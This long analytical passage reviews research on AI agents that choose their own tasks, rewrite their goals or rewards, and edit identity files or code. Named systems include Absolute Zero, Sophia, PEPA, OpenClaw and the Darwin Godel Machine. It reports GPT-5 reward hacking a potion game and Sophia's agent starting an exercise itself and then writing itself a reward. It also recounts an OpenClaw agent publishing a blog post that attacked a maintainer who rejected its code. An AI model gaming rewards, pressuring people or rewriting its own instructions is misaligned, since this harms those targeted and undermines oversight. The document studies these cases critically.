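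A system can produce many new goals without choosing its own task. *SelfGoal* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an agent a broad goal, such as making the most money in an auction, and puts it at the root of a tree of subgoals. In each round, the model selects the subgoals that would most help with the main goal in the current situation, acts with those in its prompt, then breaks them into more concrete subgoals based on what happened. The program leaves out new subgoals too similar to existing ones and stops growing the tree when several rounds in a row add nothing. For example, a bidder short of money might get from "earn more money" to "watch for bargains".

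SelfGoal had the best score in 26 of 28 combinations of seven models and four games, compared with four other methods including Reflexion. In one game, five players each chose how much to put into a shared pot, and a player got back only 40% of each token contributed. The selfish strategy is to give nothing, so a lower contribution score is better. GPT-4 agents scored 11.95 with SelfGoal, against 16.70 with the next best method. The subgoals that produced this result were new, but each was in the tree because it served the goal at the root. Without that goal, the model would have no basis for selecting subgoals.

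Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, has a much broader goal, which is to discover as many diverse things as possible. GPT-4 proposes each task with that goal in its instructions, and a separate call to GPT-4 judges whether the agent succeeded. Yang and colleagues describe how Voyager uses detailed feedback on its failures to build a library of skills written as code. The agent improves because this library grows, while the model's weights stay the same.

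An agent that chooses tasks by learning progress can keep making progress on endless trivial variations of a task. OMNI tries to avoid this by also using a language model to judge which tasks are interesting. The reason, according to Molinaro and colleagues, is that such models have learned human notions of interestingness from human data. In the original version, the agent's tasks came from a set defined by the designers.

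MAGELLAN's agent also selects from a given set of goals, but the set is very large. It plays Little-Zoo, a text game with about 20 million combinations of instructions and starting scenes, most of them impossible. For example, growing a lion requires plants, which need water, so the agent can't do it in a scene without water. Gaven and colleagues trained a small language model on 25,000 of these goals, 80% of them impossible and only 0.1% about growing carnivores. Repeatedly testing the agent on every goal would have taken too much computation, so a second copy of the model learned to predict the agent's chance of success on any goal. The program estimated progress by comparing this copy's current predictions with those of an older version. Practice on one goal could then change the estimates for similar ones.

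MAGELLAN was the only method without expert help to reach 90% success in every category of goal. On goals outside the training set, its predictions were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for a method that tracked each goal separately. A version whose goals experts had grouped learned faster, because it could dismiss all the impossible ones together. Gaven and colleagues call the predictions metacognitive, but they are a narrow self-model that covers the agent's abilities and not its purpose.

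In Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), *Absolute Zero*, the model really does write the tasks, and learns from both writing and solving them. Every task concerns a short program, its input and its output. The model must work out one of the three from the others, or in the case of the program, from several examples and a description. Python runs each proposed program to make sure that it works, then checks the answers. If s is the share of attempts that solve a task, the reward for proposing it is

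r = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1

If the model attempts each task eight times, a task it solves twice earns 0.75, a task it solves six times earns 0.25, and a task it always or never solves earns nothing. Zhao and colleagues intend this score to measure how much the model could learn from the task, but it measures only how difficult the task currently is for the model. If the model stayed at two successes in eight on one kind of puzzle, those puzzles would keep earning 0.75, although the model's learning progress on them would be zero.

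Zhao and colleagues supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. Training raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on mathematics and programming benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. This was 1.8 points above the best earlier model of its type, and those earlier models had trained on problems that people had collected. However, the original model had already learned from a lot of human code. Training changes the model's weights, but the rewards come from a fixed formula and Python's checks, unlike in systems that train on rewards they assign themselves.

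| System | Who proposes the task | Who checks the result | What counts as a good task | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfGoal | The model, by splitting a given goal | The game | One that helps with the given goal | Main goal, prompts, weights |
| Voyager | GPT-4 | GPT-4, in a separate call | One that leads to diverse discoveries | Standing instruction, weights |
| LMA3 | ChatGPT | ChatGPT | One that ChatGPT finds interesting or creative | Prompts, ChatGPT's weights |
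| OMNI | Designers; the program selects | The simulated world | One with learning progress that a language model also finds interesting | Set of tasks, way of measuring interest |
| MAGELLAN | Designers; the program selects | The simulated world | One with high learning progress | Success test, progress formula |
| Absolute Zero | The model in training | Python | One that the model solves only sometimes | Three task types, reward formula |

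These loops have self-chosen tasks but no objective revision, in the terms used earlier, because none of them can change the rule for what counts as a good task.

Zhao and colleagues report that a Llama model trained with their method occasionally produced "concerning" written reasoning, which they call an "uh-oh moment". They take it as a reason for more work on safety in training, which seems right. It isn't yet evidence of a new goal, because the reasoning would have to affect which tasks the model proposed or how it solved them, and the reward formula did not change.

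### What people and models choose

LMA3, Voyager and OMNI all rely on a language model's judgement of what is worth doing. The experiment by Molinaro and colleagues mentioned earlier, which found that copies of the same model choose alike, also shows how models choose when nobody tells them what to look for. It compared 175 people with 50 runs each of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments to predict human behaviour.

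The task was an alchemy game with six potions. On each turn, the player chose a potion, then chose two or four ingredients in order, and found out whether the recipe worked. Recipes never changed, and some potions shared a hidden structure, so solving one could help with another. After 12 practice turns with assigned potions, players had 144 turns to brew whatever they liked. A surprise test then covered all six potions and two new ones, whose recipes a player could infer from the others. People didn't know about the test and got no extra pay or course credit for learning recipes, so any effort to learn them was largely their own choice.

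The models played a text version in which the prompt contained the history of the game so far and asked, "Which potion would you like to create?" To measure how evenly a player spread its choices, the researchers used entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of free turns spent on potion i. It is 0 for a player who always brews the same potion and about 1.79 for one who brews all six equally often. These are the averages:

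| | Success during free choice | Success in the test on the six potions | Turns that repeated the last potion | Entropy of choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% | 1.41 |

GPT-5 typically found one recipe and brewed it for the rest of the game, so it did very well until the test, which covered the other five recipes. Molinaro and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the model exploited a known way to get positive feedback. That term may be a little harsh, because nobody had asked GPT-5 to learn all the recipes, and a full flask was the only sign of success in the game. But people had essentially the same instructions, and most of them looked for more recipes.

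Claude's choices are harder to defend as signs of interest, because its favourite potion in all 50 runs was whichever one came first on the list. In at least half of the runs, it also never brewed anything successfully during the free turns.

Gemini behaved most like people. It repeated itself about as often, had a similar preference for easy potions, and sometimes went through the potions in regular cycles, as people did. But its scores varied less from run to run than people's did. Every model's runs also differed more from the most similar person than people differed from one another.

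The researchers tried several ways to change the result. Asking GPT-5 to reason step by step raised its success during free choice to 99% but narrowed its choices further, to an entropy of 0.04. Telling models to act like university students taking part in a study made little difference overall. When the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves, Claude's success rose from 7% to 45%, but it still repeated its previous choice 96% of the time. A newer model, GPT-5.4, played the original game through a web browser, as people had, and tended to choose the same potions again whether or not the recipe had worked.

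In a game from another study, players filled fishing nets with one kind of sea animal at a time and lost the contents if they switched to another. People tend to stay with their first choice for longer than they should. GPT-5 stayed even longer, while Centaur switched too early. Claude switched in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each. Persistence is one sign that an agent has made a goal its own, but Claude's persistence looks more like a failure to notice better offers.

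The experiment is limited because both tasks are small games, GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning in the main version, and newer models may choose differently. It also doesn't directly test how LMA3 or OMNI uses a language model. Those systems prompt the model to look for interesting tasks, whereas in the alchemy game the model was only asked what it would like to make. A model could be good at judging what is interesting when asked to, and still default to repetition otherwise. If so, the word "interesting" in a designer's prompt strongly affects which tasks the model chooses, which would fit with how much LMA3's goals changed when the researchers swapped 11 examples.

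### Whose measure of interest?

The researchers didn't write most of LMA3's goals or Absolute Zero's programs, and couldn't have predicted them one by one. So it would be unfair to dismiss these tasks as disguised instructions, as we reasonably could with SelfGoal's subgoals. But these agents set their own goals only in the sense that they generate the tasks. The designer decided what makes a task worth choosing, either by writing a formula or by prompting a language model to judge.

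Proponents can reply that human curiosity is an inherited measure too, since nobody chooses what they find interesting. Gaven and colleagues cite experiments in which people who were free to explore used their own learning progress to decide what to practise, which is roughly what MAGELLAN's agent does. Colas and colleagues point out that other people influence most of the goals we care about, such as finishing college or learning the piano, and they meant ChatGPT to be a crude substitute for that influence. As with the capuchin monkey's first goals, the origin of the measure doesn't settle who the later goals belong to.

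I think this reply is correct as far as it goes.

*Correction: the sentence above should not be in the first person. It should read: "This reply is correct as far as it goes."*

Letting the model choose its own tasks answers the objection about where the measure came from, but leaves open whether the model ever comes to pursue a chosen task for its own sake. A child might start the piano out of curiosity, or because her parents insisted. If ten years later she practises through long periods without improvement, turns down other things to make time for it, and goes back to it after an injury, her goal no longer depends on why she started.

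An agent that follows learning progress drops a task when improvement stops, though it may still occasionally pick that task at random. In one MAGELLAN run, the agent had mastered grasping objects and growing plants after 50,000 episodes, and its learning progress was zero on every goal. The formula then did not favor any goal over another, including the ones the agent had mastered. Absolute Zero is similar, because the model earns nothing for proposing a task it always solves.

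The agent pursues learning through one task after another, and a proponent could fairly call learning its lasting end, but the designers gave it that goal. Better evidence of a self-directed goal would be an agent that kept returning to a stalled task when its formula scored something else higher, and gave up rewards to do so. Another approach is to remove both the task and the measure and see what the agent does.

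## Adding a supervisory layer that writes goals and rewards

The agents in the last section could choose their tasks but couldn't change the criteria for choosing them. Some newer designs give partial control over those criteria to a supervisory layer, which runs above the ordinary agent loop, reads the record of what the agent did, and writes its next goals. In some of these designs, the layer also writes rewards.

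Designers often describe this layer as metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that researchers use the word loosely for language models, sometimes only for calibrated confidence scores. In psychology, metacognition combines monitoring (assessing how one's thinking is going) with control (using that assessment to decide what to do next). According to *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), models may have signals about their own reliability and still fail to use them to choose actions. The library agent, for example, might correctly rate its time-zone patches as doubtful and publish them anyway.

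### Who manages the learning

Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, argue that agents can keep improving across changing tasks only if they manage their own learning. Such an agent has to assess its own abilities, what a task demands and which ways of learning work. It also has to plan what to learn next and how, and evaluate both its progress and that plan.

When the agent evaluates its plan, it reflects on how it is learning, rather than on a single attempt at a task as in Reflexion. If the library agent gets a time-zone repair wrong, it might notice through ordinary reflection that it forgot about daylight saving time. Through metacognitive reflection, it might conclude that three months of written lessons have not improved its time-zone repairs and that it should practise on old bug reports instead.

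Liu and van der Schaar call metacognition intrinsic when the agent makes these decisions and extrinsic when a fixed, human-designed procedure makes them. Metacognition is mostly extrinsic in STaR, a training method from 2022, because people chose the problems, the training method and the test of success. The model attempts the problems, with hints from the answer key where needed, and the program trains it on the attempts that reached the right answer.

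Voyager, the Minecraft agent, tracks its own abilities and picks tasks to match. It did better than a version that followed a curriculum written by experts, but it acquires every skill by the same procedure, which it can't revise. The characters in Generative Agents reflect on their own interests and relationships. Liu and van der Schaar count this as metacognitive because the reflections influence the characters' long-term development, and they found few systems, if any, that change how they learn when conditions change.

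Liu and van der Schaar expect extrinsic procedures to fail when the agent moves to a new kind of task, since training on correct answers suits arithmetic better than fine motor skills. They also expect failure as the agent's abilities grow, because a model's ability to produce solutions may improve faster than its ability to check them. Both failures are plausible. However, the three systems have different tasks, models and measures of success, so comparing them can't show that intrinsic control caused the better results. Liu and van der Schaar agree that this needs systematic study.

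An agent could do all of this without having any goal of its own. In a footnote, Liu and van der Schaar ask whether reflection is intrinsic if a human programmed the agent to reflect. They answer that it depends on who makes the decisions during learning. That definition is reasonable for their purpose, but it concerns who controls the learning, not where the agent's goals come from. The library agent could choose its own exercises, methods and tests, all to serve the instruction to maintain the library. Liu and van der Schaar also don't recommend leaving everything to the agent, because it could get stuck in unproductive loops or drift away from human values. One arrangement they suggest is for people to set the high-level objectives and the agent to manage its learning within them.

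### Sophia

Sun, Hong and Zhang (2025), in *Sophia*, are more ambitious. They describe their agent as a step towards artificial life, able to generate its own learning goals without anyone scheduling its tasks. System 1 handles perception and action, System 2 does the step-by-step reasoning, and a new System 3 supervises both. They write the policy of System 3 as

(gₜ, R_int, βₜ) ~ π₃(· | ζₜ, MEMₜ, Selfₜ)

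The inputs, on the right, are the current context ζ, the memories the program has retrieved, and a self-model, which here is a stored description of the agent's abilities, state and creed. The outputs, on the left, are a goal g, an intrinsic reward R_int, and a weighting β for combining that reward with feedback from the environment. The symbol ~ means the outputs are sampled, so the same inputs can produce different goals.

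To get these outputs, an ordinary Python program has several copies of a language model propose partial plans. It arranges the plans as branches of a tree, each with an estimated value. A "guardian" model checks each branch for logic and safety, and the program prunes those that fail. When a branch scores high enough or the search budget runs out, the program takes the goal, reward and weighting from the highest-value branch. After the episode, the program compares the predicted rewards with what happened and saves any reusable lessons.

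The supervisory layer lets the loop write more than any of the 2023 designs did. But ranking goals requires a standard, and Sun and colleagues wrote much of that standard themselves in their pilot. They gave the agent an identity goal of developing from a beginner into a "knowledgeable and trustworthy desk companion". They also put five unchangeable creed sentences in its self-model, and System 3 checked every action against them. The full design allows training to update System 2, but no weights changed in the pilot, and the agent learned only by storing successful reasoning and retrieving it later.

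The pilot was a 36-hour run of one agent in an offline web browser. A checking program reported whether each web task had succeeded. Every five minutes of simulated time, the agent received a record of what an imaginary user was doing and feeling. Sun and colleagues reported three main results:

- Between hours 12 and 18, when the user was idle, the agent carried out 13 tasks, all of which it had generated itself. They included refining its self-model, reorganising its memory and reading documentation.
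- On hard tasks, which took more than eight steps, its success rate at the first attempt rose from 20% to 60%. Success on easy tasks stayed about the same.
- When a problem came up again, the agent needed about 80% fewer reasoning steps, because it could retrieve the earlier solution.

The 13 idle tasks are the most relevant to self-direction. Sun and colleagues say that a traditional agent would have halted during those hours, but they didn't run one to check. Halting is also easy to avoid. The library agent kept working after the bug reports ran out because its developer had added one line to the prompt, and a timer plus a line like "use idle time to become a better desk companion" might well have produced a similar list of tasks. Reading documentation and tidying notes are sensible subgoals for a novice who has been told to become knowledgeable.

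Sun and colleagues also observe that every subgoal and every reward explicitly refers to at least one creed sentence, which they treat as evidence of a stable identity. These references suggest that System 3 is splitting the purpose it was given into smaller ones rather than forming new goals. They aren't strong evidence that the creed controls behaviour, either, since a model that has to check its actions against a creed will probably mention the creed whatever it does.

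One episode shows how little the agent's self-written rewards depended on outside results. System 3 had set the goal of opening a breathing exercise if the user was stressed for more than 45 minutes, and of keeping it going until the checking program confirmed three minutes of activity. When a record described the user as stressed, the agent opened the exercise, clicked the start button itself and waited 180 seconds. It then wrote itself a reward that began "I honoured Creed by proactively addressing the user's stress" and raised β to 0.68, to put more weight on external care. But the user was a stream of synthetic records that the agent could read but not alter, so the exercise could not reduce anyone's stress. It's also unclear what effect the 0.68 weighting had, because in the pilot the program formed the total reward by joining two pieces of text.

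We don't know what caused the improvement on hard tasks. Researchers usually find out with an ablation, which means removing one component and running the system again. Storing successful solutions is enough to make an agent better at similar tasks, as Reflexion had already shown with written lessons, so memory could account for the whole gain without System 3. The paper also doesn't report how many hard tasks the agent attempted or which language model it used. If there were five tasks at each point, 20% and 60% would mean one success and three successes. Even with ten tasks, the difference between two successes and six could be luck. Sun and colleagues call the pilot exploratory and leave ablations for future work, which is fair for a mainly conceptual paper, but they still credit "meta-cognitive persistence" with the gain in the abstract.

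### Three sentences and a robot dog

A later system, PEPA, shares an author with Sophia and makes the origin of its goals easier to see. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PEPA*, put a similar top layer on a four-legged robot that could ride lifts and climb stairs in an office building. The user describes the robot's personality in three sentences. From these, the top layer writes an "ultimate goal", daily goals, and an intrinsic reward that the program adds to rewards from the environment:

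R_total = R_intrinsic + R_extrinsic

At the end of each day, the layer reads the record of events, rewrites the daily goals and adjusts the reward, for example by giving more weight to resting.

Long trials on the real robot would have been expensive and risky, so the main experiment ran in a simulator and tested five personalities: lazy, playful, cautious, working and curious. On the first day, all five ran out of battery. By the third, they all lasted the full 24 hours with at least 72% of their charge left. The playful robot first planned to stop exploring below 35% battery, then raised the threshold to 40%. The lazy one increased its resting from 14.5% to 49.8% of its actions.

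The reflection responded to real failures, so it did more than paraphrase the personality. It also led all five versions to write rules about saving power, although their ultimate goals differed. Saving power is a typical subgoal, because a robot with a flat battery can't explore, comfort its owner or complete its tasks. The simulator also counted a flat battery as failure, so the robots didn't discover survival as an end for themselves.

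Liu and colleagues also put each personality in the same situation ten times. At home with a full battery and in a good mood, the lazy robot always rested, while the playful one explored half the time. This is good evidence that the three sentences influence action. It is also good evidence about where the goals came from, because they changed when the researchers changed the sentences.

The robots did not always act on the goals the layer wrote. The cautious robot's goals for the third day included trying short-range exploration on its own floor, but exploration made up 0.0% of its actions on each of the three days. When the researchers told the lazy robot to explore on a low battery, it never chose to rest.

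A version that used one large model for everything, from setting goals to choosing each action, survived as long as PEPA. It needed about 320 calls a day to a remote model, while PEPA needed one, so the separate layer saved a lot of time and computation. But the study doesn't show that goals written by a separate layer were better, or more the robot's own, than goals written by the model that acts. The study also didn't test a version without reflection.

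### The Self-Emergence Agent Architecture

Sophia and PEPA start with text about who the agent is, while the Self-Emergence Agent Architecture (Liu, 2026) starts with identical agents that have no personalities. Liu argues that agents like those in Reflexion can summarise a lesson but can't change who they are, so reflection in Liu's design changes a table of numbers that represents the agent's disposition.

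At any moment, the agent is in one of four states: calm, alert, impulsive or pessimistic. The table, P, has one row for each state, and the row lists the probabilities of moving to each of the four states next. After reflecting, the agent updates the table:

P(t+1) = normalise(P(t) + η·Δ(R(t)))

R(t) is the text of the reflection. A language model converts it into Δ, a set of changes to the table, and η controls the size of the changes. Normalising makes each row add up to 1 again. For example, a calm agent might have a 64.7% chance of staying calm and an 11.8% chance of moving to each of the other states. If Δ is 1 for staying calm and 0 for the other states, and η is 0.05, the chance of staying calm becomes 0.697/1.05, or about 66.4%. Many small changes like this could add up to a different temperament.

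The main experiment doesn't include a language model at all. Liu replaced the written reflection with a formula. Each agent has a "need", a set of three numbers that starts out the same for everyone and then changes at random. When the agent's current state suits its need, its preference V for that state rises:

V(state) ← V(state) + η·tanh(2r), where r = fit − 0.80 + noise

A higher preference makes the agent enter the state more often, which creates more chances to reinforce that preference. Small random differences between agents therefore grow into large ones. In the control condition, the program calculates r but doesn't use it.

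Liu ran groups of five agents for 600 steps and repeated the experiment 30 times with different random seeds. By the end, the average distance between two agents' tables was 1.91, compared with 0.00 in the control. This distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between entries. Its maximum for a table with four rows is √8, or about 2.83, so 1.91 is large. The agents also became predictable, and each group settled on an average of 2.8 different dominant states.

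The 0.00 follows from how the program is written, though. The control agents all start with the same table and nothing in the program can change it, so their tables can't differ. Liu reports very small p-values for the comparison, but the outcome was certain without a statistical test.

The architecture's name and theory also emphasise social comparison, but it has no effect on behaviour in this prototype. Each agent keeps a running average of what the group does, but the formula for the agent's next state doesn't use it. The agents diverge because each has its own series of random numbers.

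In the first of two more informative experiments, the environment began after 300 steps to punish whichever state each agent had come to prefer. All 150 agents switched to a new dominant state, in a median of 152 steps, and became predictable again. The time spent in the punished state fell from 94% to 6%. Agents were bound to leave that state eventually, since every visit now lowered their preference for it, but they could have drifted afterwards instead of settling again. So a feedback loop can produce stable dispositions that are still able to change.

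In the second, Liu varied η. The distance between agents was zero at η = 0, 1.07 at η = 0.01, and about 2 from η = 0.05 upwards. Within the simulation, the update caused the agents to diverge, and this didn't require a carefully chosen η. The result supports the idea that identical agents with different histories can become lastingly different, though the "history" here is random noise. The agents also differ in temperament, not goals, because the formula that determines which states suit an agent never changes.

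In the proposed design, a language model turns written reflections into changes to the table. Liu calls this conversion the design's main technical risk, and none of the reported experiments includes it.

### The inserted-profile problem

Liu used a language model, DeepSeek-Chat, only after the simulation, to interview the agents. The model answered three questions for each agent: who the agent was, how it differed from the others, and whether an experience had changed it. To measure how similar two agents' answers were, Liu divided the number of distinct words they shared by the total number of distinct words they used between them. Over 10 seeds, the average overlap was 0.267 for agents whose dispositions had changed and 0.391 for the controls. Liu concludes that the agents' internal differences appear as distinct first-person voices.

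The model got those differences from its prompt. For each agent, the prompt listed the dominant disposition, the agent's scores for cooperativeness, risk-taking and expressiveness, the group's averages, the gaps between the two, and the number and time of any changes. The instructions were to speak strictly in the first person, not to contradict the profile, and to match the tone to the disposition. So when Agent 1 said it was 0.55 above the group on risk-taking, it was repeating a number from the prompt. The prompt also included the experimental condition, and one control agent explained that its stability "fits the control condition where reflection doesn't update inertia".

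The interviews show that DeepSeek-Chat can narrate a profile faithfully, but not that it had access to anything beyond the profile. They also don't show that there was an agent for it to report on, since what changed was a table in another program. This is the inserted-profile problem, in which researchers put a description of an agent into a model's prompt and then treat the model's restatement as evidence about the agent. The restatement is scripted self-description, even when the profile is true and the model repeats it accurately.

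Liu had already obtained the result with a simpler program that filled in sentence templates from the profiles. Its overlaps were 0.57 and 0.77, in the same order. The language model was meant to rule out the possibility that the templates had created the effect. But a template has no self to express and can still produce the same pattern, which suggests that the profiles were responsible both times.

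A group discussion has the same problem. Five agents had to decide whether to send an expedition to find supplies. The prompt gave each one a disposition and instructions to stay true to it. The impulsive agent wanted to leave at once and the pessimists wanted to stay. Afterwards, each agent named the one it agreed with most and the one it agreed with least. In the published transcript, all five, including the impulsive agent itself, said they agreed least with the impulsive agent. Its stated reason was that "Agent 1 was the impulsive one rushing to go". Liu presents the vote as evidence that the agents distinguish themselves from others, but the impulsive agent's vote against itself, in the third person, suggests that the model was reading the transcript as an outsider.

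Sophia and PEPA have one advantage, because the text about who they are goes into a loop that also produces actions. PEPA's three sentences clearly affect what the robot does, so the inserted text shapes behaviour as well as self-description, although the user still wrote it.

| | Sophia's pilot | PEPA | Self-Emergence prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the layer writes | Goals, rewards in words, weighting | Goals and changes to the reward | Preferences among four states |
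| What it uses | Memories, self-model, user's activity | The day's events, robot's condition, personality | How well a state fits a random need |
| What stays fixed | Identity goal, creed, weights | Personality sentences, reflection prompt, large model's weights | The four states, the formula for fit, the update rule |
| Why agents differ | Only one agent ran | The user's sentences | Random numbers |

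### Generative Life Agents

Generative Life Agents, which E. Majumder described in a 2025 preprint, seems to come closer to revising an agent's objectives. According to Liu, its agents repeatedly perceive, retrieve memories, reflect, evolve, plan and act, and at the "evolve" step a metacognitive process explicitly rewrites their traits, interests and goals. The system can therefore change an agent's goals, whereas the Self-Emergence prototype can only make an agent more or less impulsive. Unlike Liu's agents, Majumder's start with written personas.

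How far this goes beyond Sophia depends on what the process uses to rewrite a goal. For example, a character might start as a musician who wants to finish an album, enjoy giving lessons for a month, and then get the new goal of opening a music school. If the rewriting prompt asks for goals that suit the character's experience, the designer has still provided the standard. But the persona didn't mention a music school, and a copy of the character that had a different month might have arrived at a different goal. That would be more interesting than a subgoal justified by a creed, as long as the character then gave up studio time to look for a building. If the new goal appears only in the profile and in conversation, the loop has just added detail to the character's script.

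*Evolving Agents* (2024) describes a similar loop for personality, in which reflection produces new traits, which then produce new behaviour. The researchers tested it on ten agents with ablations and controls, a stronger test than Sophia's. They found that every module helped make the agents believable and human-like. As with the characters in the simulated town, though, believable behaviour doesn't show that the agents are self-directed.

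Agents can also diverge without a layer that rewrites them. Liu cites a 2024 study by Takata, Masumori and Ikegami in which identical language model agents developed different behaviour and personalities just by communicating in a group. So if agents in a group with a supervisory layer end up with different goals, the layer may not be the reason.

### Controls that would help

To test whether a supervisory layer contributes goals, researchers could vary the inserted text and the agent's history separately. They would run several copies of the agent with each of the four combinations of two creeds and two recorded months of events. If the final goals depend on the creed and hardly at all on the month, the layer is elaborating the inserted text. If agents with the same creed reliably develop different goals after different months, history matters. PEPA's experiment covers half of this design,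 since it varied the personality but didn't give one personality several histories.

A model with a month of events in its context may act differently even without reflecting on them. To test this, a second comparison would keep the memories but remove the supervisory layer. A third would keep the layer but give it another agent's reflections. If the agent still formed the same goals, its own reflections weren't what produced them. All versions should get the same number of model calls, or a benefit from extra computation could look like a benefit from supervision.

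Removing parts of the inserted text one at a time can also reveal unexpected influences. *Challenge of Realistic Personas in Social Network Simulations* did this with simulated social media users. After losing certain parts of their personas, the agents began to form ties across party lines, even though their political identification remained. For Sophia, the equivalent would be to delete the creed sentences one by one and see which idle tasks disappear.

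The interviews need their own controls. The simplest is to give the model an invented profile with no simulation behind it. If the answers are just as distinct, which seems very likely, then distinct answers aren't evidence about the simulation. Researchers could also give an agent another agent's profile and see whether its self-description matches the profile or its own past behaviour. The hardest version would remove the profile and ask the model to predict its own choices, which is closer to what introspection experiments attempt. At the very least, the prompt shouldn't reveal which condition the agent is in.

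A stated goal is also more convincing if the agent has to give something up to pursue it. *MicroVerse* puts agents with a fixed "soul file" of values, moral boundaries and goals into a world where water runs out and every step uses up resources, then measures how far they drift from the file. This tests whether agents stay loyal to an identity they were given, but similar scarcity could also test a new goal. For example, Sophia's agent might have to choose between reading documentation it had picked for itself and doing a task that scored higher under its original reward.

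Liu and van der Schaar suggest testing metacognition directly, by measuring how efficiently the agent learns an unfamiliar task or checking whether it can estimate how hard a task will be. These tests would show whether System 3 manages learning well, but an agent could pass them while pursuing only the goals in its prompt.

The simplest control for Sophia would be to repeat the six idle hours with System 3 switched off, keeping the same memory and model and adding one line that tells the agent to use its free time well. If the agent still found about 13 things to do, and they were similar to the original ones, little of the behavior could be attributed to the supervisory layer.

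## Letting the system rewrite its instructions, code or weights

Sophia's agent could write goals but not edit the creed it checked them against, and PEPA's robots could not change the three sentences describing their personalities. Some other systems can edit instructions of this kind (p in the earlier notation), and a few can edit the program that runs them (the update rule U) or the weights of the model inside it (θ). This doesn't necessarily bring them closer to having goals of their own, because a system could rewrite almost all of itself and still be working towards a score that someone else defined.

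### Identity files

OpenClaw is an open-source program that runs a language model agent over many sessions. It stores the agent's identity and memory in text files. One of these, SOUL.md, describes the agent's personality, values and communication style. According to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, the agent reads this file at the start of every session.

New OpenClaw agents start with the *SOUL.md template*, which opens with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." Its last line tells the agent, "As you learn who you are, update it." The agent is also supposed to tell its user if it changes the file. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* recommends using the file for traits such as tone, humour and bluntness, and explains that the program inserts it into normal sessions, "so it has real weight".

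An edit that the agent makes to SOUL.md on Monday is therefore part of its instructions on Tuesday. By default, a purpose that the library agent saved in its notes would count only as information, but an agent with SOUL.md can change p itself and could add a new purpose to it. The edits alone are weak evidence of self-direction, though, because the last line of the template asks for them, and an agent that rewrites its file after a month may only be following that instruction.

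In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected it. The agent replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and published its SOUL.md, which Shambaugh discusses in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator had told the agent to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and submit the fixes. After that, the operator claimed, most of their messages were replies of five to ten words, and they neither ordered the attack nor read it before it appeared. These are some of the lines in the file:

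| Line in MJ Rathbun's file | In OpenClaw's default file? | Likely author |
|---|---|---|
| "You're not a chatbot." | Yes | OpenClaw |
| "Your a scientific programming God!" | No | Probably the operator, given the misspelling |
| "Have strong opinions." | Yes, without "strong" | Unknown |
| "Don't stand down." | No | Unknown; the operator doesn't know when it appeared or changed |
| "Champion Free Speech." | No | Unknown; the operator can't date it, but the misspelling "ammendment" suggests a person |
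| "This file is yours to evolve." | Yes | OpenClaw |

The advice to read the file, check the context and search before asking for help also came from the default wording, which is preserved in *SOUL.md* (2026), a user's copy from March. That copy includes a line instructing the agent to earn trust through competence, which is missing from MJ Rathbun's file. It is unclear who removed it.

Nobody has established who wrote the lines that differ from the default. The misspellings suggest a person wrote them, and the operator had a reason to play down their part. But the agent had permission to edit the file, and it had spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where it could have picked up ideas. The agent's account, "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me," doesn't settle the question.

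Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an agent. He thought the operator most likely wrote several of the lines and the agent then made some edits.

Even if the agent itself wrote "Don't stand down", that line is about how to behave while doing a job the operator gave it. The blog post served the same job, since it was an attempt to shame a maintainer into accepting code. "Champion Free Speech" has less to do with fixing bugs, so it is a better candidate for a new goal in its own right. But one angry blog post isn't enough to show that it was one. The agent would have had to keep pursuing free speech even when that interfered with its coding.

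Better records would have settled much of this. *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) describes a design that keeps SOUL.md separate from an interaction log and lets users put both under version control. If the agent and its operator saved changes under different accounts, the history would show who added each line and when.

The paper also proposes detecting drift by giving the agent a fixed set of questions, converting the answers into a short code, and counting the positions that differ from the code recorded at the start. This can show that the answers have changed, but not why. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models from several companies, which could have changed the answers without any edit to the file.

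*MicroVerse*, the simulated world where water runs out, is closer to a controlled experiment. Each agent has a fixed profile and a copy that it can edit. Once enough important memories have accumulated, the program shows the model both versions and some of those memories, and the model decides whether to revise the copy. The program also saves the current profile at regular intervals, whether or not it has changed, so agents that revise often don't dominate the record. The design makes it clear who made each edit. However, the agent sees its original profile every time it acts, which could keep it close to where it started, much as the character sheet could in the simulated town.

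### Code

An agent's code determines how it calls the model, which tools it has and often what its prompts say, so an agent that can edit its code can often edit its instructions too. The theoretical ideal is the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. It may rewrite any part of its software, including the part that searches for improvements, but only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. Such proofs are impractical for real agents, so *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces them with experiments.

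The system starts with a single coding agent in an archive, then repeats these steps:

1. Select a parent from the archive.
2. Have the parent modify its own code to produce a new agent.
3. Test the new agent on programming problems.
4. Add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

The archive can keep an agent that scores worse than its parent, because a change that doesn't help immediately may make a later improvement possible. The best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages. As *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out, the language models stayed frozen, so the improvement came from the code around them.

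The objective didn't change either, because the researchers chose the benchmarks. An agent could write into its prompt that its purpose was to produce elegant code, but its score would still depend on solving the problems.

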